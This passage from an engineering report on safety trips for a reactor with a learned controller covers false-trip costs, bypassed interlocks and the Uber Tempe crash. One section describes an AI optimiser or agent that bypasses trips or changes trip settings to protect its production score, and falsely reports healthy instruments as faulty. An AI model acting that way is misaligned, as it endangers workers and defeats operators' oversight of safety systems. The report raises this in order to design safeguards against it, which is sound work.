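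The plant also needs to decide in advance how many demands are too many. If the true rate is 0.8 a year, the chance of two or more demands in a given six months is only about 6 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to return the reactor to conventional control and investigate after a second demand in that time.

The demand rate affects the test schedule too. As a rule of thumb, HSE suggests proof-testing a trip about ten times as often as demands occur. A yearly test fits that rule with the conventional controller, which has one demand in ten years, but the network has one every 15 months and would need a test about every six weeks. A yearly test is still acceptable under the PFD calculation, but the company should be ready to explain why it hasn't followed the guidance.

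### Evidence an assessor should see

HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* describes what British assessors look for in the control and instrumentation part of a site's safety report, including a full list of safety functions, specifications, test reports and an example of the modification procedure in use. A plant with a learned controller needs several more documents.

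| Evidence | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|
| List of safety functions, each linked to a hazard | A hazard has no safeguard except the network's good behaviour |
| Safety requirements specification with a demand rate | The rate dates from before the network, or has no source |
| Diagram of every path between the network and the trip | Nobody has compared it with the installed cables, or it leaves out operators and maintenance |
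| Dependent-failure analysis | It covers the loss of power and air but not disturbances in them |
| Results of the fault-injection tests | The engineers tested only commands that the network normally sends |
| Completed proof tests, with the reasoning behind their frequency | They stop at the safety controller, or leave out the lines to the vessel |
| List of zones and conduits | The supplier's remote connection is missing |
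| List of people and computers able to change trip settings | It includes the team that maintains the network |
| Record of tools used to write and check the trip logic | A language model produced both the code and the expected test results |
| Log of demands, with a cause for each | It counts accidents but not trips |
| Change records for the network, the alarm limits and the process | The version in service differs from the last one approved |
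| Comparison of recent operation with the validated range | It uses averages, which hide short periods outside the range |

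## What false trips and downtime cost

A separate trip costs money even in years when it prevents no accident. The company has to buy and test equipment that does nothing on most days, and production stops whenever the trip acts, whether or not there is a real hazard. To weigh these costs against the benefit of a learned controller, an engineer needs to know what a stop costs, how often stops happen and what causes them.

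### What an hour of downtime costs

Most published figures come from companies that sell maintenance. ABB, which makes and services motors and drives, surveyed 3,215 plant maintenance leaders for its report *Value of Reliability* (2023). The median cost of an hour's outage was $124,669. Respondents chose from ranges, so the median is only an estimate within the range from $101,000 to $150,000. Answers varied widely, with 10 per cent putting the cost at $10,000 or less and 3 per cent at over $1 million.

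Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) gives a much wider spread between industries, from $36,000 per hour of downtime in consumer goods to $2.3 million in car manufacturing. Siemens, which sells software that predicts machine failures, based its figures on 181 online interviews with staff at large companies between April 2019 and March 2023, about 45 for each of four sectors. It extrapolates from this small sample that downtime costs the world's 500 biggest companies 11 per cent of their revenue.

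An earlier edition of the same survey covered 72 multinational companies, according to MarketScale's *What's the True Cost of Machine Downtime?*. The table combines both editions.

| Sector | ABB, per hour | Siemens survey, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Food, drink and consumer goods | $85,000 (food and drink) | $36,000 |
| Metals and heavy industry | $71,000 (metals) | $187,500 (earlier edition) |
| Chemicals | $128,000 | Not surveyed |
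| Oil and gas | $144,000 | $220,000 (earlier edition) |
| Energy and power | $179,000 | Not surveyed |
| Cars | Not listed | $2.3 million |

Part of the difference arises because Siemens interviewed only large organisations. Siemens also counts lost revenue, wages, repairs, emergency parts and contractual penalties as costs, but a stopped plant uses less raw material, and one with spare capacity can make up some of the lost production later. Adding wages to lost revenue can count the same money twice, because the revenue would have paid the wages.

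Downtime costs reported within a single survey can be hard to reconcile. Control Global's *Fluke Reliability tackles industry's silent crises* (2026) reports a survey for Fluke, which sells maintenance software and instruments. US respondents put the average cost of downtime at $400,000 an hour, with up to $13.8 million for one incident and $207 million for a week. At that hourly cost, $207 million means more than 500 hours of downtime in a 168-hour week, which a company could reach only by adding up several plants or production lines.

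ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, a later survey of 3,600 decision-makers, found that 76 per cent put the hourly cost of downtime between $10,000 and $500,000, and 7 per cent put it higher. That range is probably a fairer summary of the evidence than any average.

Researchers with no product to sell have measured related costs, but not the hourly cost of a stopped chemical plant. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, estimated that preventable maintenance problems cost American makers of discrete goods, such as machines and furniture, $119.1 billion in 2016. Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator 2* (2026) uses representative surveys of electricity customers to estimate what power cuts cost them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*, which builds on an earlier Berkeley Lab calculator, puts the average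 for commercial and industrial customers above $4,000 per outage in every state. That average includes shops and offices, so it doesn't indicate what stopping a chemical reactor would cost.

A plant can better estimate the cost of a stop by comparing what it expects to happen with and without one. *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants*, a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), models the electricity market with a nuclear unit running and again with it offline. The difference in market price gives the cost of replacing the unit's energy. A chemical company can similarly compare its expected profit with and without a stop, accounting for spoiled material, late deliveries and the production it can recover.

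The calculations below assume that each trip of the invented reactor costs $1 million, which is about eight lost hours at ABB's figure for chemicals. The real cost could easily be a tenth of this or several times as much, so the engineers should repeat the calculations with their own figure.

### How often plants trip, and the risk of restarting

Public data on false trips are scarce, but nuclear power plants offer a useful upper limit. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted unplanned reactor trips from operators' reports to the regulator. In 2022, the largest category, general transients, had 34 events in 86 reactor-years of operation, or about 0.4 per reactor-year, compared with an average of 0.96 since 1988.

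That category includes false trips, but also manual shutdowns and trips that followed real equipment failures. The false-trip rate in 2022 was therefore below 0.4, but the total doesn't show how far below. A nuclear plant also has many more sensors and trip functions than the invented reactor. Even so, the data are stronger evidence than the surveys because they come from reports on actual trips rather than managers' estimates.

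A false trip can also create danger. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards during restoration among the possible consequences. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* describes startup and shutdown as significantly more hazardous than normal operation.

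Safety and Health Magazine's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* reports that incidents are five times more likely during startups than in normal operation, and that a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil found that half of incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. These figures are old, and LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* notes that newer data to confirm the 50 per cent are not readily available, although the industry still considers it about right.

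Suppose restarting the reactor takes 12 hours, and each of those hours carries five times the normal risk of an incident. One restart then adds as much risk as 48 hours of normal operation. One trip a year would add only about 0.5 per cent to the annual risk, but one a week would add 28 per cent, so tripping far too often is unsafe as well as expensive.

### False-trip rates for the reactor

One faulty transmitter doesn't necessarily stop the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish between spurious operation of a device, a spurious trip of the safety function, and a spurious shutdown of the process. Voting keeps a device's spurious operation from causing a spurious trip of the safety function.

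Assume that each pressure transmitter gives a false high signal 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. This rate, written s, is separate from the rate of dangerous failures in the PFD calculation. A single transmitter causes 0.044 false trips a year, or one in 23 years. With 1oo2 voting, either of two transmitters can trip the plant alone, so the rate doubles to 0.088. (Strictly it is slightly lower, because a fault that affects both transmitters causes only one trip.)

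With 2oo3 voting, the plant trips falsely only if a second transmitter gives a false signal before a technician has repaired the first. The first can be any of the three, and either of the other two can complete the vote during the repair time R. That gives 3s × 2sR, or 6s²R. Common causes, which affect a fraction β of the failures, have to be added:

false trips per hour for 2oo3 ≈ 6s²R + βs

With an eight-hour repair time and a β of 5 per cent, independent failures cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ false trips per hour, or one in about 95,000 years. Common-cause failures cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.0022 a year, which is nearly all of the total.

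| Transmitters | False trips per year | Cost per year at $1 million a trip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.044 | $43,800 |
| 1oo2 | 0.088 | $87,600 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0022 | $2,200 |

Adding a third transmitter to a 1oo2 pair and changing the voting to 2oo3 therefore saves about $85,000 a year and raises the PFD only slightly. Two transmitters that must agree (2oo2) would cause about as few false trips as 2oo3, but the trip would fail if either one stuck at a low reading. With a single shutdown valve, the 2oo2 trip would miss even the reactor's SIL 2 target.

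The 2oo3 result depends on prompt repair. If a technician takes a month to replace a faulty transmitter, the rate rises from 0.0022 to 0.0031 a year, because a second false vote during that month would cause a false trip. β has a larger effect, and a value of 10 per cent doubles the rate.

The formula also leaves out much of what stops real plants. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, a paper that develops more detailed formulas, points out that fail-safe design makes a system prone to spurious activation. If the reactor's power supply fails once in 20 years, it causes 0.05 false trips a year, at a cost of $50,000. That is more than 20 times the cost of the transmitters' false trips, so a second power supply would be a better purchase than a fourth transmitter. The formula omits technicians' mistakes too, such as working on the wrong transmitter while another is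 out of service.

### What the separation costs

The shutdown valves cause more false trips than the voted transmitters. If each valve closes falsely 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, for example because its solenoid burns out, one valve causes 0.0175 false trips a year, at a cost of $17,500. Adding a second valve in series makes the trip more likely to work when it is needed, but it also doubles the number of false trips, because either valve can stop the feed.

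The table adds invented prices for buying, installing and testing the SIL 3 trip. It spreads the purchase price over 20 years without interest and assumes technicians do the tests during a yearly planned shutdown.

| Part | Purchase, per year | Testing, per year | False trips, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three transmitters, $10,000 each | $1,500 | $3,000 | $2,200 | $6,700 |
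| Safety controller, $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Not included | $10,000 |
| First shutdown valve, $80,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $17,500 | $26,500 |
| Second shutdown valve, $80,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $17,500 | $26,500 |
| Whole trip | $14,500 | $18,000 | $37,200 | $69,700 |

Of the $69,700, only the second valve is a cost of using a learned controller. The reactor needs a trip whatever controls it, and the conventional controller needs everything else.

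If the control system used the trip's transmitter instead of its own, the company would save only about $1,500 a year. In the design with a single trip transmitter, this would raise the expected frequency of a burst vessel from 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The saving would cover the added risk only if a burst vessel cost the company less than about $38 million, including any deaths and injuries. Even if it cost less than that, sharing the transmitter wouldn't be justified, because the frequency would be far above what the company tolerates.

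Using fewer trip transmitters can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier design, building the limiter as a SIL 1 safety function allowed the trip to use one transmitter instead of three. Leaving out two transmitters saves $3,000 a year in purchase and testing but adds $41,600 a year in false trips. Although one transmitter satisfies the safety calculation, the plant should use three to avoid the cost of those trips.

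### How much the network has to earn

The network raises the number of demands on the trip from 0.1 to 0.8 a year. Tripping is the correct response to these demands, but it still stops production each time. The additional 0.7 trips cost $700,000 a year, almost 20 times as much as all the false trips in the table.

The network also makes the second valve necessary. Not counting the cost of the software and the people who maintain it, the benefit the network must bring depends mostly on the cost of a trip.

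| Cost of one trip | Additional demands | False closures of the second valve | Buying and testing the second valve | Benefit needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $70,000 | $1,750 | $9,000 | About $81,000 |
| $1 million | $700,000 | $17,500 | $9,000 | About $727,000 |
| $5 million | $3.5 million | $87,600 | $9,000 | About $3.6 million |

In the middle row, the threshold equals less than six hours of production at ABB's figure for chemicals. If that hourly figure were all lost output, a controller that raised output by 0.1 per cent would more than pay for the additional trips. A learned controller can therefore be a good investment even if it causes eight times as many trips, but the safety requirement still applies in full, and the company still has to install the better trip first.

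Testing could change the result. Under HSE's rule of thumb of ten tests for every demand, a system with 0.8 demands a year would need about eight tests a year. If seven of these required a planned stop at an assumed $200,000 each, the stops would cost $1.4 million a year, twice the cost of the additional demands. The company would then have a strong reason to reduce the demand rate, or to install a bypass line that lets technicians close one valve at a time without stopping the feed. The bypass line would need its own safeguards, because someone could leave it open.

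A limiter on the network's outputs saves more money than any change to the trip. If it cuts demands on the trip from 0.8 to 0.17 a year, it saves $630,000 a year, and the network then has to earn only about $97,000. The company saves this much even if the limiter is ordinary software that it can't count in the safety calculation. In that case it has to keep the SIL 3 trip, which costs $26,500 a year more than the SIL 2 version. Certifying the limiter as a safety function to save that $26,500 would probably not be worth the trouble.

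### What false alarms from a learned trip would cost

Now suppose that a neural network replaces the 8 bar limit and decides once a second whether to trip the reactor. It makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If one in a million is a false alarm, the expected number of false trips is:

31,536,000 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 32 per year

At $1 million each, the 32 false trips would cost $32 million and, under the restart assumptions used earlier, raise the yearly risk of an incident by about 17 per cent. A network that classified 99.9999 per cent of normal readings correctly would be unusable in a plant, even though it would look excellent in most tests.

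To match the 2oo3 transmitters, the network could cause only 0.0022 false trips a year:

0.0022 / 31,536,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision

That is one false alarm in about 14 billion decisions. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate directly would take about 1,360 years of operation without a false trip. This is less of a problem for transmitter makers, because they can pool failure records from thousands of identical devices and calculate the effect of voting with simple arithmetic and an estimate of β.

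Both results assume that the decisions are independent, so that every false alarm causes a separate trip. But real readings change little from one second to the next, and an unfamiliar condition that causes network errors may last for minutes. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next second, the 32 false decisions come in about three runs of ten seconds each. The plant then trips roughly three times a year instead of 32, which is still more than 1,000 times the rate for 2oo3.

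The same assumption makes a common remedy, waiting for three alarms in a row before tripping, look much better than it is. If errors were independent, they would almost never stop the plant, because the chance of three in a row would be 10⁻¹⁸ per decision. With errors that persist as described, about 81 per cent of the runs last at least three seconds, so the plant would still trip falsely between two and three times a year. The two-second wait would also let the pressure rise by up to 0.2 bar in a fast upset.

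### Reducing downtime from outside the trip

A learned component can save the most money by helping the plant avoid real demands, because they cost so much more than false trips. It can do this without any connection to the trip.

Maintenance prediction is the most common use. Software looks for patterns in vibration, temperature or motor current that tend to precede a failure, and the plant replaces the part at a planned stop. Siemens reports that its customers halved unplanned machine downtime and cut maintenance costs by 40 per cent, but it gives no comparison group, and suppliers are most likely to write about customers with good results. Siemens's survey found that the average plant most recently lost 27 hours a month, down from 39 in 2019. Siemens credits predictive maintenance for much of this, but the mix of companies changed slightly from year to year, and the pandemic disrupted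 production in between.

ABB's 2023 survey is less convincing on this point. Companies that maintain equipment according to its condition reported a 42 per cent increase in uptime within a year, compared with 35 per cent for those that follow a fixed schedule. A plant that runs 80 per cent of the time can't increase its uptime by more than 25 per cent, so many respondents must have started from very low uptime or misunderstood the question.

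The independent evidence points in the same direction but doesn't isolate the effect of learned software. NIST found that the quarter of factories that relied most on repairing things after they broke had 3.3 times more downtime than the quarter that relied on it least. This correlation may not be causal, because badly run factories may have both more breakdowns and less planning. OMEP's *NIST Machinery Maintenance Cost Study*, a manufacturing adviser's request for survey participants, mentions reductions in downtime of 35 to 45 per cent after companies improved their maintenance. Manufacturers reported these figures themselves, and according to the page, they don't tell the whole story.

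At the reactor, a model that detected worn solenoids in time to prevent half of the valves' false closures would save about $17,500 a year. The company could gain far more by applying the same methods to the feed pump, the cooling valve and the control transmitter, whose failures cause real demands. The shutdown valves would still need all their proof tests.

With early warning, the plant can also reduce its load before it reaches the trip point. In the reactor, a model might detect from temperatures and flows that unreacted material is building up while the pressure is still normal. Conventional logic could then halve the feed for an hour. A warning based on pressure alone would often come too late, because the time between the alarm and the trip ranges from 200 seconds in a slow upset to 10 seconds in the fastest, and the control valves need 5 seconds to move.

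Measured results for load reduction before a trip are hard to find, so the following figures are invented. Suppose load reduction prevents half of the network's 0.8 demands a year, saving $400,000, and each unnecessary reduction costs $20,000 in lost output. The company then breaks even at 20 unnecessary reductions a year. If the model decides once a second and its false alarms are independent, it can have a false-alarm chance of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per decision and still break even. This is about 9,000 times the chance allowed for a learned trip that had to match the 2oo3 transmitters.

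A looser requirement still applies. At one false alarm in a million decisions, the 32 unnecessary reductions a year would cost $640,000, and the company would lose money. Operators would probably also start to ignore the warnings. If the warning model misses an upset, the plant still trips at 8 bar, as it would without the model.

The plant should record every load reduction together with the trips, because the reductions could otherwise hide a controller that keeps driving the pressure up.

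### Does separation force the limits to be too conservative?

Critics of strict separation argue that it keeps useful information out of the trip decision. The 8 bar limit allows for a fully open feed and no cooling, which is far more margin than a mild upset needs. If the pressure is rising by only 0.02 bar per second and the cooling works, it rises another 0.2 bar while the valves close, and material already in the vessel adds 0.3 bar. Even with 0.2 bar allowed for measurement error, a trip at 9.3 bar would keep the relief valve shut.

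A learned trip that recognised mild upsets could therefore wait longer, and some of those upsets would settle by themselves. If half of the 0.8 demands a year were of this kind, unnecessary stops at the fixed limit would cost $400,000 a year. A plant that ran closer to its limit to increase yield would lose more. A comparison that counts only instrument failures as false trips leaves out this loss.

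The trip could safely hold off only if the upset were certain to stay mild. The network could open the feed or close the cooling valve a second later, when the pressure is already at 9 bar and it is too late to keep it below 10. A learned trip doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the outcome depends on what the network does next.

Engineers can often recover some of the lost range by changing equipment. Shutdown valves that closed in four seconds instead of nine would reduce the allowance for the response from 1 bar to 0.5 bar and raise the highest acceptable trip point to 8.5 bar, even in the worst case. An assessor could check the closing time with a stopwatch. If the faster valves avoided a quarter of the 0.8 demands, they would save $200,000 a year, more than the assumed $160,000 price of the two original valves.

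The $400,000 figure also overstates the economic case for a learned trip, because the network would have to avoid unnecessary stops without adding many of its own. One additional false trip every two and a half years would cancel the whole gain, which corresponds to a false-alarm chance of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per decision if the errors are independent. Early load reduction could prevent some of the same stops while leaving the fixed limit in place.

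These replies are less persuasive where engineers can't solve the problem by buying a faster valve or a stronger vessel. Such equipment won't prevent needless stops by a robot that shares its workspace with people, and a vehicle that brakes for every object beside the road is of little use. In these cases, learned sensing inside the safety function might reduce stops, and the production saved may be enough to pay for the additional evidence.

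## Bypassed and defeated interlocks

Disabling a trip ends the stops within minutes, while faster valves and better controllers take time and money. At the hypothetical reactor, where each trip costs $1 million, a permanent bypass would save up to $800,000 a year in stops caused by the network. It would also leave only the relief valve to protect the vessel, which would burst about once in 125 years. A manager who ran the plant this way for 30 years would have almost a four in five chance of never seeing a burst, and might well conclude that the plant had never needed the trip.

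### How often people disable safeguards

The best-known figures come from Germany's accident insurers. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, used two questionnaires to study the problem for HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV. In the general questionnaire, 940 people from metalworking companies and their insurers estimated, without counting, what share of protective devices on machines was permanently or temporarily disabled. About 65 per cent of respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. The average estimate was almost 37 per cent, according to the full German report, now published by DGUV. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

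The other questionnaire covered 202 cases in which inspectors found a disabled safeguard or employees pointed one out. This sample can't show how common the practice is, but it helps explain why people do it. About a quarter of the operators said that disabling the safeguard made the work faster or more productive. Others wanted a better view of the process or a quicker way to clear faults, and in over 9 per cent of cases the work couldn't be done without disabling the safeguard. Where people had disabled a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40 per cent of the machines offered no safe way to do the task.

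In 69 per cent of cases where people disabled a safeguard for a particular operating state, they left it disabled when the machine returned to automatic running. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The report's explanation is that operators become more convinced a manipulated machine is safe with each day that passes without incident.

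DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020 to 2022 online survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on the rest. The figure doesn't establish an improvement since 2006, because the earlier survey asked about devices rather than machines and covered only metalworking. For wood and metalworking companies, the English version gives 39.6 per cent, but the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6 per cent.

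Managers' attitudes appear to matter. Where a manager had tolerated defeating, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9 per cent where managers had not. The correlation may partly reflect other differences, such as company size. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to manipulated safeguards and cites this survey. However, the published questionnaire covered only whether an accident had ever happened, so it can't be the source of an annual total.

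### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, designers should foresee that people may defeat an interlock. The final draft of the current edition defines defeating as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Readily available objects include coins, adhesive tape and spare actuators.

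DGUV's research institute developed a method for assessing the incentive to defeat a safeguard. ISO 14119 has adopted the method, according to *MaSeM*, DGUV's web page for the software version. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains the steps. For each safeguard, the assessor lists every task in the machine's life, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults. Someone who knows the machine then says whether each task is possible with the safeguard working, and rates each benefit of defeating the safeguard as none (0), slight (+) or clear (++).

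Applied to the door of the invented robot cell, the method might give these results:

| Task | Possible with the interlock working? | Benefit of defeating it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting finished parts | Yes | ++, no stop every three minutes | Present |
| Clearing a dropped casting | Yes | +, quicker restart | Present |
| Watching the grip up close while adjusting it | No | Not rated | High |
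| Cleaning after the shift | Yes | 0 | Low |

The door's overall rating is "high" because the worst task determines it. DGUV forbids averaging the task ratings, since a bypass made for a rare adjustment may stay in place all year. A machine rated "high" does not meet the European safety requirements for machinery.

The designer should reduce the incentive to defeat the interlock before making the switch harder to cheat. For adjustments, the cell needs a set-up mode in which a trained technician can move the arm at a safely limited speed with the door open. A turntable could carry finished parts out through the fence, so that the operator rarely has to open the door. The vision model also affects the incentive, although it has no connection to the interlock. In the later survey, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often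 defeat safeguards, so a model that causes the arm to drop more castings gives operators more reason to tape over the switch.

If some incentive to defeat the interlock remains, Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster on ISO 14119, calls for further measures, such as attaching the actuator permanently. SHP Online, a safety magazine, also lists blocking access to the switch, coded actuators and regular automatic tests. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) suggests that the control system compare the safeguard's signals with the work sequence. If parts keep leaving the robot cell but the door never seems to open, somebody has probably defeated the switch.

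### Bypasses that a plant needs

Some bypasses are legitimate, such as a maintenance override, which takes a device out of the safety function while a technician tests or repairs it. At the reactor, an override lets the technician calibrate one pressure transmitter while the other two stay in service.

A start-up override temporarily suspends a trip that would otherwise keep the plant from starting. Suppose the reactor also had a trip on low cooling flow. The flow is zero before the pump starts, so the trip would prevent every start. The override should end as soon as the flow reaches normal, or after a fixed time if it hasn't by then.

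Muting automatically suspends a safeguard while something harmless passes. In the robot cell, sensors could recognise the trolley that brings new castings and mute the scanner while the trolley rolls through the opening. These sensors and their logic are part of the safety function, so the vision model must not supply the muting signal.

All three need limits in the design. A maintenance override also needs a procedure, for which these would be reasonable rules at the reactor:

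| Control | Rule for a maintenance override |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The shift supervisor approves it, and a key switch on the safety controller allows only one transmitter at a time |
| Time limit | It ends after eight hours unless the supervisor approves it again |
| Compensating measure | The two remaining transmitters stay in service, and nobody works on them |
| Display | A lamp on the trip panel stays lit, and each shift reports the override to the next |
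| Log | The safety controller records the start, end, reason and approver, and adds up the hours |

Bypassing the whole trip calls for a stronger compensating measure. An operator watching the pressure is a poor substitute, because a fast upset leaves too little time to react. A locked hand valve that keeps the feed too low for the pressure to reach 10 bar would be better. If the plant has no such measure, it should stop the reactor before bypassing the trip.

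### What a bypass does to the PFD

A fully bypassed trip has a PFD of 1. If this lasts for a fraction f of the operating year, and the trip otherwise has its calculated PFD, the average is:

average PFD = f + (1 − f) × calculated PFD

Bypassing an interlock for one per cent of a year, or 87.6 hours, adds about 0.01 to its average probability of failure on demand. That is twice the target of 5 × 10⁻³ for the reactor with its conventional controller.

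| Reactor and bypass | Average PFD | Burst vessels, compared with the tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller, SIL 2 trip, no bypass | 4.61 × 10⁻³ | 0.9 times |
| The same, whole trip bypassed for 1% of the year | 1.46 × 10⁻² | 2.9 times |
| Learned controller, SIL 3 trip, no bypass | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 times |
| The same, one transmitter bypassed for 1% of the year | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 times |
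| The same, whole trip bypassed for 1% of the year | 1.05 × 10⁻² | 17 times |

If the whole trip is bypassed for 1 per cent of the year, the expensive SIL 3 design performs in the SIL 1 band. The company can bypass the whole trip for only about 82 minutes a year and stay within its target. Bypassing one transmitter does over 200 times less harm, even if the two remaining transmitters must agree before the plant trips, so it is worth paying for the ability to bypass one device at a time.

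The calculation assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. That is often optimistic, because people tend to bypass trips during start-ups, repairs and faults, when upsets are more common.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Two braking functions that might have helped were unavailable, for different reasons.

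The car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking. Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

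Uber's own system did hold back its brakes to avoid false alarms. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator. After that second, the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

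The operator was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system under development, but found that the design removed layers of protection without adequately replacing them.

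For a plant adding a learned controller to existing equipment, the disabled Volvo system is the more useful warning, because the independent protection was off exactly when the experimental controller was on. The obstacles to running both were solvable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. An assessor should therefore ask which original safeguards stop working when the new controller takes over, and should not accept incompatibility as sufficient reason to leave them off.

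The suppression used up one of the last 1.2 seconds, just as waiting for several alarms in a row uses up time before tripping the reactor. Uber later removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

The comparison has limits, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Uber therefore had a safety reason as well as a practical one to avoid false alarms. A false trip at the reactor mainly costs money, though restarting carries some risk. Volvo's braking system also had to recognise a pedestrian from camera and radar data, which is much harder to verify than checking a pressure limit.

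### When software wants the uptime

So far, people have been the ones bypassing interlocks. A learned optimiser rewarded for production has the same incentive, because every trip lowers its score. If it can change the trip point or start a bypass, it may do so because that is the highest-scoring action it has found, without any intent to cause harm.

Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward is weak protection. Bypassing the reactor's trip saves up to $800,000 a year and adds about 0.008 burst vessels a year, so an optimiser that estimated both correctly would choose the bypass if the penalty were below $100 million. An optimiser that learned only from the plant's records would do worse, because those records contain no burst vessels and so the penalty would not count against the bypass.

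An AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks through other programs, could also act faster than a person and on many units at once. Disabling a safeguard took 12 minutes on average in the 2006 study, while an agent with write access might bypass every trip on a site in seconds. Hidden switches and coded actuators wouldn't stop it. ISO 14119's definition of defeating mentions objects such as coins and adhesive tape but doesn't clearly cover a software command.

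The software must therefore be physically unable to bypass an interlock or change a trip setting. At the reactor, the one-way link and the key switch on the safety controller ensure this. An agent may draft a bypass request or remind the supervisor that a bypass is about to expire, but it shouldn't be able to end one, because a technician may still be working on the equipment.

An agent that can't start an override might still create the conditions for one, for example by reporting a healthy transmitter as faulty or by putting the plant into start-up mode. The safety system should therefore use its own measurements to decide when a start-up override applies, and a technician should confirm a reported fault at the instrument. Supervisors may also approve an agent's requests out of habit, so the yearly limit on bypass hours should apply to all bypasses, including those an agent proposes.

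Recent guidance supports these restrictions only in part. The warning about safety decisions in the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers only large language models, not an optimiser like the reactor's network. DGUV's 2025 guide tells manufacturers to make the misuse of special operating modes difficult or impossible, but it was written for cases involving human operators. Until a standard addresses software directly, the plant should state in its own safety requirements specification that no learned component or AI agent can start, extend or end a bypass, or change a trip setting.

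## When a learned component is proposed for the safety function itself

A pressure limit protects the hypothetical reactor well because the hazard shows up in one measurement. A person in a cluttered scene is much harder to sense. Laser scanners and light curtains detect that something is there, but not what it is, so they work best in areas that should otherwise be empty.

### Hazards that simple devices sense badly

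Suppose a wheel loader operates in a scrapyard where people also work on foot. A scanner near the ground would stop the loader for every heap of metal, so the owner relies on the driver, who misses one in ten people stepping into the loader's path. A learned camera system could brake for people and ignore scrap. Even if it missed one person in five, the driver and camera together would miss only one in 50, if their mistakes were independent and the driver stayed as attentive as before. A rule that bans the camera because it can't reach PL d would leave one in ten people unnoticed.

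This is the best argument against excluding learned components, because here excluding them reduces safety as well as output. But the argument depends on the driver still watching for people. If the driver starts to rely on the camera and misses more than half of the people, the loader becomes more dangerous than it was without the camera (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

The argument is much weaker for the reactor, because a fixed pressure limit already protects against the vessel bursting, and a learned warning system can reduce the feed early without being part of the trip.

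### Adding stops, permitting motion, or working alone

How much evidence a learned sensor needs depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose the robot cell gets a learned camera that covers the same opening as the laser scanner. The scanner misses one person in 1,000 and the camera misses one in 100. The scanner stops the robot 200 times a year for trolleys. The camera mistakes 20 of those trolleys for people, and another 30 times a year it detects a person when nothing is there. All these figures are invented.

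| Arrangement | The robot stops if | People missed | Unnecessary stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | The scanner detects something | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| Camera can only add stops | Either device detects something | 1 in 100,000 if misses are independent, 1 in 1,000 at worst | 230 |
| Camera can permit motion | Both devices detect something | About 1 in 91 if misses are independent, 1 in 100 at best | 20 |
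| Camera alone | The camera detects a person | 1 in 100 | 50 |

An add-only camera can't directly weaken the protection, because the robot still stops every time the scanner triggers a stop. This is true no matter how bad the camera is or how its mistakes overlap with the scanner's. The camera does, however, cause 30 more unnecessary stops. An add-only network would be far more disruptive in the reactor, where even one false alarm in a million decisions could stop the plant dozens of times a year.

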